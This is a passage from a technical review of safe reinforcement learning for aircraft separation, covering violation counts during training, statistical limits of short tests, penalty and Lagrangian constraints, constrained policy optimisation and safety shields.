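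Even an agent that learned very quickly would have had hundreds of violations. D2MAV-A runs 30 episodes in parallel before each update of the network, so the first 900 flights all use the untrained policy. In sector B, about 590 of them would lose separation.

These estimates count aircraft, and every loss of separation involves at least two, so the 170,000 aircraft would correspond to at least 85,000 separate events. The estimates also cover training only up to convergence, although it continued to 100,000 episodes.

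Violations can rise during training before they fall. In *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* (2026), which covers mission planning rather than separation, a PPO agent without safety constraints went through a phase of frequent violations before it reached its final rewards. In two runs of one scenario, its violation rate over 200 missions peaked at 67.5 and 70.5 per cent, then fell to 12.0 and 17.5 per cent. That agent could also defer a mission, whereas a separation agent cannot defer an aircraft already in the sector. Still, a separation agent could go through a similar phase, for instance if it learned to slow every aircraft down before it learned which ones should give way.

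For a second estimate, Sharifi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Separation Assurance between Heterogeneous Fleets of Small Unmanned Aerial Systems*, simulated two delivery companies with ten drones each on crossing routes near Dallas. Each company trained its own policy. The simulation counted an NMAC whenever two drones came within 100 metres of each other, then removed both. Random policies produced 7.99 NMACs per episode. Rewards levelled off after about 1,200 of the 2,500 training episodes. If NMACs fell in a straight line to near zero over that period, there would be about 4,800 per training run. An NMAC here is a much closer approach than a loss of separation in the D2MAV-A estimate.

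### What a run without violations proves

No episode can score more than 30, so D2MAV-A's convergence criterion requires 150 perfect episodes in a row. This sounds strict, but a long training run offers many chances to meet it. If a fixed policy loses separation in a share $p$ of episodes, independently of one another, the average wait for 150 perfect episodes in a row is

$$\frac{1-(1-p)^{150}}{p\,(1-p)^{150}}$$

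episodes. A policy that loses separation in 1 per cent of episodes would meet the criterion after about 350 episodes on average. At 3 per cent it would need about 3,200, which is still a small part of a run of 100,000.

Sector A shows that a converged policy is not necessarily safe. D2MAV-A converged there first and trained for another 96,000 episodes, but it still had a loss of separation in the test. Its average score of 29.99 over 200 episodes means that 2 of 6,000 aircraft failed. They were evidently one pair that came too close, because one episode with a score of 28 and 199 perfect ones would produce the published standard deviation of 0.141. Brittain, Yang and Wei speculate that random arrivals may sometimes make it impossible to keep aircraft 3 miles apart with speed changes, and they would alert a human controller in such cases.

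The other two sectors had no losses in the test, but that does not make the loss rate zero. Suppose that each aircraft has the same probability $p$ of losing separation, independently of the others. The probability of 6,000 aircraft without a loss is then $(1-p)^{6000}$. Setting this to 5 per cent gives the highest rate that the test leaves plausible at the usual 95 per cent level:

$$(1-p)^{6000} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{6000} = \frac{1}{2000}.$$

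When a test finds no losses of separation, the 95 per cent upper limit on their rate is about three divided by the number of trials, which statisticians call the rule of three. If about 1 in 2,000 aircraft lost separation, a test of this size would still have a 5 per cent chance of finding none.

But the aircraft are not independent, because a loss of separation always involves at least two of them, so treating each episode as one trial is safer. With 200 episodes, the upper limit is a loss in 1.5 per cent of episodes. If each of those episodes involved one pair, 1 in 1,000 aircraft would lose separation, twice the first figure. The lack of losses in sectors B and C also does not prove that D2MAV-A is safer there than in sector A. A policy that lost separation in one episode in 200 on average would have a 37 per cent chance of completing 200 episodes without a loss.

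These limits apply only to traffic like that in the test, which used the same sectors and arrival pattern as the training, and in which every aircraft had the positions and speeds of the others. Brittain, Yang and Wei also varied the number of aircraft from 10 to 100, and the share without a loss of separation stayed constant. However, they kept the intervals between arrivals the same, so the traffic lasted longer but was no denser. *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM* (2025), a study of urban air traffic, found that policies trained on one or five scenarios did slightly worse on new scenarios. With ten or fifteen training scenarios, the difference was negligible.

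### From losses of separation to accidents

In aviation, a target level of safety is a maximum accident rate, usually expressed as fatal accidents per flight hour. A loss-of-separation rate is not directly comparable to it, because most losses of separation do not end in a collision.

Actual accident rates give a sense of scale, although they are results, not targets. ICAO (2025), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, counted 95 accidents on scheduled commercial flights in 2024, or 2.56 per million departures, and ten of them were fatal. Human Progress' *Global airline safety improved as accident rates fell in 2025* cites ICAO figures that put the drop in fatal accidents in 2025 at 0.27 to 0.11 per million departures. These rates include accidents of every kind, so the rate of mid-air collisions must be lower.

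The tests in sectors B and C covered 6,000 flights, with no losses of separation and therefore no collisions. If the aircraft are treated as independent, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 500 collisions per million flights through the sector, about 4,500 times the fatal accident rate for 2025. The policy may be far safer than this limit, but the tests included too few flights to tell.

A test that brought the limit down to 0.11 per million would need about 27 million flights without a collision, or 909,000 episodes. Brittain, Yang and Wei trained D2MAV-A for 100,000 episodes in three to five hours on a single workstation. At that speed the test would take 27 to 45 hours, so the number of flights is not the main obstacle. Even 27 million simulated flights would be weak evidence about real ones if the simulator left out the situations that cause collisions. The limit would also have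 to be lower for a single sector than for a whole flight, because a flight usually crosses several sectors.

Some studies report a risk ratio instead of an absolute rate, dividing the probability of an NMAC with the system by the probability without it. In a 2023 study of air taxis over New York, Brittain and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.05 when at least 95 per cent of the aircraft used their new policy, or one NMAC for every twenty that would have happened without it. The ratio alone cannot show whether a system meets a target level of safety, because the number of NMACs that remain also depends on how common they were to begin with.

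Losses of separation also don't lead to NMACs at a fixed rate. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* measured both. In the busiest traffic of its training environment, the best model had no NMACs in the test, but pairs of aircraft spent a combined 4,060 seconds per episode, more than an hour, closer than 5 nautical miles. The policy may not have caused all of this, because aircraft could enter as little as 60 seconds apart. At 120 knots that is a gap of 2 nautical miles, so two aircraft on the same route could begin with less than the minimum separation.

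### Why a good training curve can coexist with violations

An agent's reward combines safety with other aims, and those aims can dominate the total. In *Diffusion-RL Based Air Traffic Conflict Detection and Resolution Method*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained an agent to fly one aircraft to a waypoint through dense traffic. Its policy starts from random noise and removes it in ten steps to produce a decision. They compared their method with PPO and three others over 10,000 episodes.

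PPO finished training with a slightly higher reward than the new agent. In 1,000 test episodes with 48 other aircraft, however, PPO lost separation in 10.7 per cent of episodes and had an NMAC in 6.4 per cent, compared with 2.8 and 1.2 per cent for the new agent. Li and colleagues also split the test reward into a part for reaching the goal and a part for safety. The goal part was −98.05 for PPO and −95.80 for the new agent, and the safety part was −2.14 and −1.98. Safety made up about 2 per cent of the total, and the safety part differed by only 0.16 between the agents, although their NMAC rates differed fivefold. A difference that small would not be visible on a training curve that climbs from about −1,500 to −100.

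Similarly, in the drone study by Sharifi and colleagues, two learned policies flying together had a better average reward than a learned policy flying with a rule-based one, but they also had about 37 times as many near mid-air collisions (NMACs), at 0.22 per episode instead of 0.006. Sharifi and colleagues attribute the mixed pair's lower reward to the rule-based drones' inefficient speed changes.

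A badly scaled reward can offset the penalty for violations. The D2MAV-A paper lists the slope $\beta$ as 0.05, which turns the distance penalty into a bonus. Unless this is a misprint, an agent that spent three steps 9 miles from the nearest aircraft would earn enough reward to cancel the penalty for one step inside 3 miles.

Safety scores can also mislead if a paper gives only their average. Sharifi and colleagues report that 97.75 per cent of drones completed their missions when both fleets used learned policies, so about 1 drone in 44 had an NMAC. Episodes covered about 12 minutes and averaged 0.22 NMACs, so there was roughly one every 55 minutes of simulated time, well after the rewards had levelled off. A median can hide even more violations. In sector C, one method compared with D2MAV-A had a median score of 30 out of 30, but its mean of 28.76 implies that 248 of 6,000 aircraft lost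 separation.

A low count may also reflect a lack of traffic. At the intersection in the drone study, random policies had only 0.10 NMACs per episode, compared with 0.77 for the rule-based method, because few of their drones reached the intersection. Most had already had an NMAC at an earlier merging point.

### What a paper should report

The basic figure is the cumulative number of violations. If $n_k$ is the number of separate losses of separation in training episode $k$, the total after $K$ episodes is

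$$N(K) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} n_k .$$

A count of violations during training should include those caused by the random actions the agent takes to explore. It should also use one separation minimum throughout. Li and colleagues began training with 3 other aircraft and a loss-of-separation threshold of 4.5 kilometres, and raised these in stages to 36 aircraft and 10 kilometres. Two aircraft 8 kilometres apart therefore counted as a violation at the end of training but not at the beginning.

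Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026), in *CRAX*, a set of safety tests for simulated robots, use a different measure of cumulative violation. With $C(t)$ as the safety cost per episode after $t$ steps of training and $d$ as the permitted cost, it is

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1-T_0)} \int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max\big(C(t)-d,\,0\big)\,dt .$$

A value of 0.5 means that the cost exceeded the limit by half the permitted amount on average over the training period from $T_0$ to $T_1$. In one task, in which a simulated humanoid must keep below a speed limit, all but one of the methods compared this way exceeded the limit during training, but all of them met it at the end, so a table of final results would not show the violations. Nor would it show that the method that learned fastest on average also had the highest cumulative violation on seven of the eight tasks.

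This measure suits tasks in which some cost is acceptable. For aircraft, a plain count of losses of separation is also necessary. If the permitted cost were one loss of separation per episode, an agent with exactly one loss in each of 17,390 episodes would have a cumulative violation of zero.

A count needs a measure of severity beside it, because an approach to 2.9 miles is much less dangerous than one to 500 feet. *Transformer-based Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Separation Assurance in Structured and Unstructured Airspaces* already calculates a suitable scale for its reward:

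$$\frac{r_{\text{LOS}} - d}{r_{\text{LOS}} - r_{\text{NMAC}}},$$

where $d$ is the distance to the nearest aircraft and the two radii are the thresholds for a loss of separation and an NMAC. The value is 0 at the edge of the protected zone and 1 at an NMAC. With thresholds of 5 nautical miles and 500 feet, a closest approach of 4 miles scores about 0.2 and one of 1 mile about 0.8.

The interval at which the simulator measures distance also affects severity. Li and colleagues move their aircraft in steps of about 30 seconds. Two aircraft flying head-on at 800 kilometres an hour each close more than 13 kilometres in that time, while the threshold for an NMAC is 0.2 kilometres. If the program compares positions only at the end of each step, the two could fly through each other without the program recording an NMAC.

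Exposure is the amount of flying in which the violations happened. Flight hours and the number of encounters between aircraft are both useful measures because they make it possible to compare a sector of 30 aircraft with one of 10. They also help identify agents that have few violations only because they do little. In one scenario of the mission-planning study, some constrained agents never earned more than the reward for standing down.

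A paper should also give results for several random seeds, the numbers that determine the random choices in a training run. Brittain, Yang and Wei do not mention repeated runs, so another run in sector B might have converged much earlier or later than episode 17,390. Tomilin and colleagues trained each method with 20 seeds to see how many are enough. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the final scores was about ±90 per cent of the mean with two seeds, ±40 per cent with three and ±22 per cent with five. On two tasks it was wider with 20 seeds than with three, because the first three runs happened to give similar scores. Separate results for each seed are better than an average, because an average of 0.22 NMACs per episode over five runs could mean 0.22 in each run, or none in four runs and 1.1 in the fifth.

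Recent aircraft studies publish only part of this information. Li and colleagues plot only reward during training. The transformer study simulated about 75 days of traffic for each training run and used three seeds, but its training curves show only returns and entropy. Sharifi and colleagues plot NMACs per episode during training, averaged over five seeds, but give no total. Their curve falls towards zero, with occasional NMACs until the end. The most complete record is in *Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning*, which is not about separation. It lists the number of violations among all 8,000 training missions for each of its 21 runs.

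## Penalties and constraints in the training objective

The most direct way to discourage violations is to change what the agent optimises. D2MAV-A subtracts a fixed penalty from the reward. Another approach sets a limit on the average number of violations, and the learning algorithm adjusts the penalty until the policy meets that limit. Both methods update the network after the agent has acted, so neither can stop an unsafe action before it happens.

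### How large a fixed penalty should be

A fixed penalty determines how the agent weighs separation against everything else in the reward. Suppose the penalty is 1 for each step inside the separation minimum and 0.001 for each speed change, ignoring discounting and the graded penalty. A speed change then raises the expected total reward only if it lowers the expected number of steps inside the minimum by more than 0.001. Even a perfectly trained agent would therefore hold its speed when the risk of a one-step loss of separation is 1 in 2,000.

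If the penalty for a loss of separation were only 0.01, the agent would accept any risk below 10 per cent to avoid one speed change. If it were 1,000, the agent would change speed to remove a risk of two in a million, so almost any nearby aircraft would trigger a manoeuvre. For D2MAV-A, Brittain and colleagues recommend only that the penalty for a speed change be much smaller than the constant $\alpha$ in the distance penalty.

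Designers of collision avoidance systems usually choose the penalty weight by testing different values. In *Optimized and Trusted Collision Avoidance for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2016), a drone is penalized once for leaving its planned path and receives a penalty of $\lambda$ for a collision. Designers can find an acceptable balance between the two by sweeping over values of $\lambda$ or by bisection. *Optimizing Collision Avoidance in Dense Airspace using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019) uses separate weights for closeness, sharp turns, near mid-air collisions (NMACs) and alerts. The alert penalty discourages the system from reacting to every slight risk, which would interrupt flights too often.

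A small change in the penalty weight can have a large effect. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) trained a simulated four-legged robot that earned reward for running in a wide circle but had to stay inside a narrower safe region. With a penalty weight of 1, the robot earned the reward but left the safe region far too often. With a weight of 5, it mostly stayed inside but never learned to earn any reward. An aircraft cannot stand still, so the equivalent of this second failure in air traffic would be an aircraft that keeps slowing down or turning away and takes far too long to reach its exit.

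Wang, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Explainable and Safe Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Air Mobility*, describe the tuning of reward terms as tedious and dependent on expert knowledge. They also note that the agent receives only the sum of these terms. A long, safe detour and a short route with a loss of separation can have the same total, so the agent cannot tell them apart. Wang and colleagues therefore trained two networks, one for reaching the destination and one for maintaining separation.

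The form of the penalty matters as well as its size. In the drone study by Sharifi and colleagues, an NMAC incurs a penalty of 1 and removes both drones from the simulation, so they receive no further penalties. If a drone's expected total reward for the rest of its flight were below −1, it would score better by having an NMAC at once. In *Integrated Noise and Safety Management in UAM*, separation competes with noise and energy use, and the separation penalty is capped at 1. Once the penalty reaches that cap, a worse situation does not increase it, while noise and energy use still affect the reward.

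### Setting a limit instead of a price

A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) keeps safety out of the reward. The designer defines a separate cost $c_t$, for example 1 for each new loss of separation, and a limit $d$. The agent then has to find the policy with the highest expected return $J_R$ among those whose expected cost,

$$J_C(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t c_t\Big],$$

is no more than $d$. The designer no longer has to guess how many speed changes a loss of separation is worth, and can state the acceptable number of losses directly.

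Discounting gives later losses of separation less weight. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and 12-second steps, a loss after 20 minutes counts as 0.37 of a loss, so a limit of 0.1 on the discounted count would permit an average of 0.27 losses per episode if they all happened that late. The example below counts losses without discounting.

Most algorithms solve the problem with a Lagrangian, which turns the constraint back into a penalty:

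$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_R(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0.$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is the price of one loss of separation. If it never changed, this would be an ordinary fixed penalty. Instead, the algorithm alternates between improving the policy at the current price and adjusting the price. *Integrating LTL Constraints into PPO for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the usual adjustment, with $\hat J_C$ as the measured cost and $\eta$ as the step size:

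$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(\hat J_C - d)\big).$$

Suppose that the limit is 0.1 losses per episode, the step size is 0.05 and the multiplier starts at zero. The first batch of episodes averages 12 losses. The new multiplier is

$$\max\big(0,\; 0 + 0.05 \times (12 - 0.1)\big) = 0.595.$$

The Lagrange multiplier stayed at zero until the algorithm had measured violations. With 30 episodes per batch, as in D2MAV-A, about 360 losses of separation would have happened by then. Starting with a high multiplier would not have prevented them, because an untrained network acts the same way whatever the multiplier is. Yang, Wang and colleagues call the Lagrangian method "a post-violation remedial approach" in *Proactive Constrained Policy Optimization with Preemptive Penalty*.

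One update to the multiplier $\lambda$ may also be too small. In PPO, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda$ times an action's cost advantage (the extra losses of separation expected from it) from its reward advantage. With $\lambda = 0.595$, an action that adds 0.3 to the return and 0.4 to the expected number of losses scores $0.3 - 0.595 \times 0.4 = 0.062$. The score stays positive until $\lambda$ reaches 0.75, and until then the policy update makes this dangerous action more likely.

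The penalty also depends on the unit of the cost. If the designer counted losses per aircraft in an episode of 30 aircraft, the measured excess would be 30 times smaller, and so would the rise in $\lambda$. Each loss would also add only a thirtieth as much to the cost, so the same 12 losses would raise the effective penalty for a loss by only 1/900 as much.

### Overshoot and oscillation

The multiplier rises much faster than it falls. In the example, a batch without losses of separation lowers it by $0.05 \times 0.1 = 0.005$, so it would need 119 such batches to fall from 0.595 to zero. During that time the agent may be needlessly cautious. Once the multiplier has dropped, the agent may return to risky behaviour, and the multiplier rises again only after new violations.

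Achiam and colleagues saw this in the robot that ran in a circle. It stayed close to the limit until about iteration 350, when it learned to run and its cost spiked. They also started the multiplier at 1,000 in two simpler tasks, which kept the policy within the limit but could greatly reduce its reward.

A study of road vehicles, *Epigraph Form Reinforcement Learning-based Safe Trajectory Tracking Control* (2026), attributes oscillation in its two Lagrangian baselines to the same feedback. After a violation, the multiplier grew quickly and scaled up the policy updates, which destabilised learning. In two of the three types of training scenario, starting multipliers between 4 and 6 made the vehicle follow its path less accurately without making it much safer. The study used a single random seed, so its results do not show how much of this was due to chance.

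One remedy is to adjust the multiplier with a feedback controller. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, gives code for a PID update, which depends on the current excess, the accumulated excess and the latest change. With its default settings, the 12 losses above would raise the multiplier by 0.833. But if the next batch had 4 losses and all later ones had none, the accumulated excess would keep raising the multiplier for about 150 more batches, so the method still needs tuning. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) adds an estimate of the disturbances acting on the cost and reports less oscillation, though only in simulation.

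Another remedy is to start counting cost before a violation happens. The drone in *Lightweight Safe Reinforcement Learning for End-to-End UAV Navigation* (2026) has to avoid obstacles rather than other aircraft. Its cost includes a term that grows as it enters a margin $d_{\text{safe}}$ around an obstacle:

$$\frac{\max(d_{\text{safe}} - d_{\min},\, 0)}{d_{\text{safe}}},$$

where $d_{\min}$ is the distance to the nearest obstacle. For aircraft with a 3-mile minimum, a designer could set the margin at 5 miles. An approach to 4 miles would then cost 0.2 and push the multiplier up without any loss of separation. The price is that the limit would no longer be a number of losses.

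### What a limit on the average allows

A policy that meets an average limit of 0.1 losses of separation per episode may have one loss in every ten episodes, or ten losses in one episode out of a hundred. Both meet the constraint equally well. The constraint also allows a policy to be safe in common traffic patterns but unsafe in a rare one. In *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, Yu and colleagues (2026) make the more general point that a reinforcement learning policy trained on an average can fail in uncommon situations that a better policy would have kept safe.

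A stricter formulation sets a limit for every state, with a separate multiplier for each. Since there are too many states to list, a second network estimates the multipliers. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that the ordinary update makes this network oscillate severely. Its approach includes a penalty on the squared violation, which takes effect before the slower multipliers have adjusted. In the paper's experiments, the approach improved both safety and return over earlier methods, but the agent still had to learn which states were dangerous.

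### Constrained policy optimisation

Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), the method of Achiam and colleagues, tries to keep every intermediate policy within the limit. It calculates a new multiplier at each update instead of carrying one over. From data collected with the current policy $\pi_k$, it predicts the cost of a new policy $\pi$ and accepts only policies for which

$$J_C(\pi_k) + \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}\big[A_C^{\pi_k}(s,a)\big] \le d \qquad \text{and} \qquad \bar D_{KL}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_k) \le \delta.$$

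Here $A_C$ is the cost advantage of an action, averaged over the states the old policy visits and the actions the new policy would choose. The second condition limits how far the policy can move in one update, because the prediction is reliable only near the old policy. Among the policies that meet both conditions, CPO picks the one with the highest predicted reward.

Achiam and colleagues prove that the true cost after such an update is at most

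$$d + \frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\,\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2},$$

where $\epsilon$ is the largest expected cost advantage, positive or negative, of the new policy's actions in any state. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.01$, the second term is about $1{,}400\,\epsilon$. If the new policy's action added just 0.01 expected losses in the worst state, the bound would be about 14 losses per episode, more than the 12 that the untrained policy had in the example. Actual violations may be far lower, but the theorem does not rule out 14.

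The guarantee also assumes that a single update can reach a policy that meets the limit, that the expected values are exact, and that CPO solves the update problem exactly. In practice, CPO estimates the values from samples and solves a simplified version of the problem. An agent that starts from random weights usually fails the first assumption because its cost is far above the limit. CPO then ignores the reward and takes a step that only reduces the cost. The agent keeps violating the limit until enough of these steps have brought the cost down to it.

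In Achiam and colleagues' experiments, CPO came close to the limit on all the simulated robot tasks and stayed there more steadily than the method with a running multiplier. This was partly due to a safety margin, since the cost on most tasks included a learned estimate of the probability of soon entering an unsafe state.

### A measured comparison from air mission planning

*Constraint-Aware Decision Support for Tactical Air Mission Planning* has the nearest measured comparison of these methods, though its task is planning air strikes, not separating aircraft. The agent makes one decision per mission, choosing among 8,640 plans that differ in route, weapons and timing. A mission violates the constraints if fewer than 90 per cent of the crewed aircraft survive, if one returns with less than 15 per cent of its fuel, or if one enters closed airspace. The agent can also stand down, which violates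 no constraints and earns a reward of about 0.34.

The study trained seven learners on five scenarios, three times each, with 8,000 simulated missions per run. Six of the learners were constrained, each with a violation limit of 5 per cent. PPO-Lagrangian uses a Lagrange multiplier, and a variant of it also receives a map of the closed airspace. FOCOPS computes an update similar to CPO's in a simpler way, and ASCPO limits an upper estimate of the cost instead of its average. HardNet-PPO can choose only plans that a learned risk model accepts, except for a small allowance of riskier trials.

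| Learner | Violations in 8,000 training missions (three runs) | Violation rate in the last 1,000 | Mean test reward | Test missions deferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 2,760; 3,027; 4,332 | 30–61% | 0.686 | 0% |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 922; 1,092; 1,416 | 4–13% | 0.581 | 27% |
| PPO-Lagrangian with map | 787; 848; 1,139 | 4–15% | 0.570 | 20% |
| CPO | 675; 587; 963 | 4–5% | 0.497 | 55% |
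| FOCOPS | 570; 599; 533 | 1–6% | 0.500 | 47% |
| ASCPO | 1,643; 1,360; 2,028 | 14–19% | 0.349 | 95% |
| HardNet-PPO | 332; 317; 327 | 1–2% | 0.574 | 26% |

PPO-Lagrangian had about a third as many training violations as unconstrained PPO. But every run of the learners that constrain only the cost still had more than 400 violations, which is 5 per cent of the 8,000 missions. Each run had only 40 policy updates, and the multiplier in both Lagrangian versions was still rising at the end. ASCPO, which builds on CPO's update, was above the cost limit at the start of every update. In half or more of its updates, no policy within reach met the limit, so the step could only reduce the cost, and ASCPO never learned the task.

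Unconstrained PPO took routes through closed airspace because its reward included no penalty for doing so. In one scenario, such a route earned about 0.035 more than an open one. All three PPO policies took a route through closed airspace in every test mission.

In the two hardest scenarios, PPO found a safe and effective plan in three of six cases, each time after the phase of frequent violations described earlier, when its violation rate peaked at 65 per cent or more. In the other three cases, its violation rate ended at 75 per cent or more. Five of the constrained learners, excluding ASCPO, stood down or turned back in 23 of their 30 cases in these scenarios and found a safe and effective plan in only three.

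The study explains this with a calculation. An agent needs 59 trials without a violation to show with 95 per cent confidence that a plan violates the constraints at most 5 per cent of the time, because $0.95^{59} \approx 0.05$. A constrained agent may never reach that number. HardNet-PPO stopped exploring a scenario for about 20 missions after each violation. In one of the hard scenarios, two of its runs sent the aircraft to attack only 58 and 64 times during exploration, and violations occurred in 55 of the 58 missions and 54 of the 64. The study suggests the same cause for the other constrained learners but did not test it.

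Some learners also met the limit on average but exceeded it in one scenario. One CPO policy violated the constraints in 3.4 per cent of its test missions overall, but all the violations were in a single scenario, where the rate was 17 per cent. The number of violations also depended on how the policy chose its actions. PPO-Lagrangian had 12 violations in 3,000 test missions when it always used its most probable plan and 174 when it sampled plans, as it does during training.

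These numbers would not apply directly to aircraft separation. Much of the constrained learners' restraint came from standing down, which a separation agent cannot do. They also made only one decision per mission, so they had no credit assignment problem.

### Constrained learning for aircraft separation

Pang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with MAF-Net for Safe Trajectory Planning*, applied constrained learning to separation. Their simulated sector is 200 nautical miles on each side and contains moving thunderstorms. Aircraft fly through it at 400 knots, must stay at least 5 miles apart, and can turn by up to 30 degrees every 12 seconds. The agents learn with a multi-agent version of deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), an off-policy method for continuous actions. They call their constraint method constrained policy optimization (CPO),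 but the formula they give is a Lagrangian without CPO's limit on the size of each update.

The constraint limited the rate of losses of separation, counting both aircraft and storms, to 1 per cent. The agents took about 4,000 of the 20,000 training episodes to get below this limit, and they occasionally exceeded it again after episode 14,000.

In 100 test runs with eight aircraft, the trained agents had no losses of separation between aircraft and a 5 per cent rate of losses with storms. The rates for aircraft and storms were 1 and 15 per cent with ordinary DDPG, and 17 and 1 per cent with a conventional path planner. By the rule of three, a true rate of up to 3 per cent of runs is still plausible after 100 runs without a loss, so the test was too small to confirm that the agents met the 1 per cent limit, even between aircraft.

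The study also can't show how much the constraint contributed, because Pang and colleagues did not train the same agents without it, and the reward already included a penalty of 10 for a loss of separation, equal to the bonus for reaching the exit. They note that constrained training does not guarantee a safe action at any given moment, which is why they added a network that replaces unsafe headings before the aircraft fly them.

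## Shields that remove unsafe actions during training

A shield sits between the agent's decision and the aircraft, like the network of Pang and colleagues. It removes actions that would lead to a loss of separation, or replaces the agent's choice with a safer one. The designer computes the shield from a safety rule and a model of how the aircraft move, so it can block a dangerous action that the agent has never tried. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) brought this idea into reinforcement learning from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs.

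### Building a shield for two aircraft in trail

Suppose two aircraft fly the same route, with the leader at a constant speed and the follower initially 20 knots faster. Every 12 seconds, as in the system of Brittain and Wei, the follower can slow down, hold its speed or speed up. When it slows down or speeds up, its speed changes by 0.5 knots per second.

The designer first writes the safety rule that the gap must always be at least 3 nautical miles. The designer then builds a model of the aircraft, which needs only two numbers, the gap $g$ in nautical miles and the closing speed $v$ in knots. The model is much smaller than the simulator because it can leave out anything that does not affect separation, such as the follower's destination.

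The third step is to find the safe set, the states from which the follower can still keep separation. Slowing from a closing speed of $v$ to zero takes $2v$ seconds at an average closing speed of $v/2$, so it uses up $v^2/3600$ nautical miles. As long as the follower is the faster aircraft, the safe set therefore consists of all states with

$$g \ge 3 + \frac{v^2}{3600}.$$

At 20 knots, the gap shrinks by 0.11 miles while the follower matches speeds, so the follower has to start slowing when the gap is at least 3.11 miles. The table shows what each action does at a gap of 3.15 miles.

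| Action | Gap after 12 seconds | Closing speed after 12 seconds | Smallest later gap if the follower then slows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 3.09 miles | 14 knots | 3.04 miles |
| Hold | 3.08 miles | 20 knots | 2.97 miles |
| Speed up | 3.07 miles | 26 knots | 2.89 miles |

A check that looked only one step ahead would allow all three actions, because the gap is still above 3 miles after 12 seconds. But if the follower holds its speed, no later action can prevent a loss of separation. A shield has to check whether the next state lies in the safe set, and here only slowing down leads to such a state. At this closing speed, holding is safe if the gap is at least 3.18 miles, and speeding up is safe if it is at least 3.26 miles.

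In more complicated traffic there is usually no simple formula, so a computer finds the safe set by working backwards from the states that break the rule. It marks those states as dangerous, then marks every state from which the surroundings could force a move into a marked state, whatever the agent does. It repeats this step until a pass adds nothing new. In the example, the first pass marks gaps below 3.057 miles at a closing speed of 20 knots. The next three passes raise the limit to 3.093, 3.110 and 3.111 miles, and the fifth changes nothing. The time this takes grows in proportion to the size of the model, according to *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview in *Communications of the ACM*.

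The finished shield permits an action if it leads to another safe state. Every safe state has at least one such action, so an aircraft that starts in the safe set can stay there as long as the model is right. Alshiekh and colleagues also prove that their shield blocks an action only if some behaviour allowed by the model could then make a violation unavoidable.

### Masking the choice or replacing it

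A shield can give the agent a list of safe actions to choose from (pre-shielding, or action masking), or let the agent choose freely and replace any unsafe choice (post-shielding).

With a mask, a PPO agent sets the probability of each unsafe action to zero and scales up the others:

$$\pi_m(a \mid s) = \frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\sum_{b \text{ safe}} \pi(b \mid s)} \quad \text{for every safe action } a.$$

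Suppose the gap is 3.20 miles, so that speeding up is the only unsafe action. How often the aircraft then slows or holds depends on the type of shield:

| Shield | Slow down | Hold | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Mask | 0.375 | 0.625 | 0 |
| Replacement by a random safe action | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Replacement by the nearest safe action | 0.30 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Replacement by a fixed action, slowing down | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

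A mask keeps the relative probabilities of the safe actions the same, and the learning algorithm has the probabilities the agent actually used. Replacing unsafe actions changes how often the aircraft takes each action but not the policy's probabilities. Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2022), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that this mismatch can be a problem for on-policy methods such as PPO, which learn from the actions of the current policy.

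In DQN, the mask has to apply in two places. The agent explores at random among the safe actions only, and the update also considers only safe actions in the next state $s'$:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow Q(s,a) + \eta\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a' \text{ safe in } s'} Q(s',a') - Q(s,a)\Big),$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate. Without this second restriction, the update could use the value of an action that the shield never lets the agent try. That value would be a guess left over from the start of training, and if it were too high, the error would spread to earlier states.

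Post-shielding is easier to add because it works with any learning algorithm. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent rank its actions so that the shield can carry out the highest-ranked safe one. A developer can also add a post-shield after training. In *Enabling Safety-Critical Wireless Communications via Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), drones learn in simulation without a shield and get one only for real flights, where they hover if the shield predicts a violation. This set-up does not reduce violations during training, and airliners could not use the same fallback because they cannot hover.

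### Which action receives the reward

Suppose the agent chooses to hold at 3.15 miles and the shield makes the aircraft slow down instead. The reward that follows belongs to slowing down, but the agent chose to hold. Krasowski and colleagues distinguish four ways to handle this:

- The algorithm credits the reward to holding. The agent then has no reason to stop choosing it, because the shield always turns it into something safe.
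- The algorithm credits the reward to holding but subtracts a penalty. The agent can learn that holding is a bad choice here without ever losing separation.
- The algorithm credits the reward to slowing down. This describes correctly what happened, but it leaves the agent's estimate for holding unchanged, so an agent that overrates holding may keep choosing it.
- The algorithm stores two records, one with the penalty for holding and one with the reward for slowing down.

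When a shield replaces an action, crediting the reward to the executed action suits off-policy methods such as DQN and SAC. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* recommends this for post-shields in general. Krasowski and colleagues expect on-policy methods to do better with the reward credited to the action that the policy chose.

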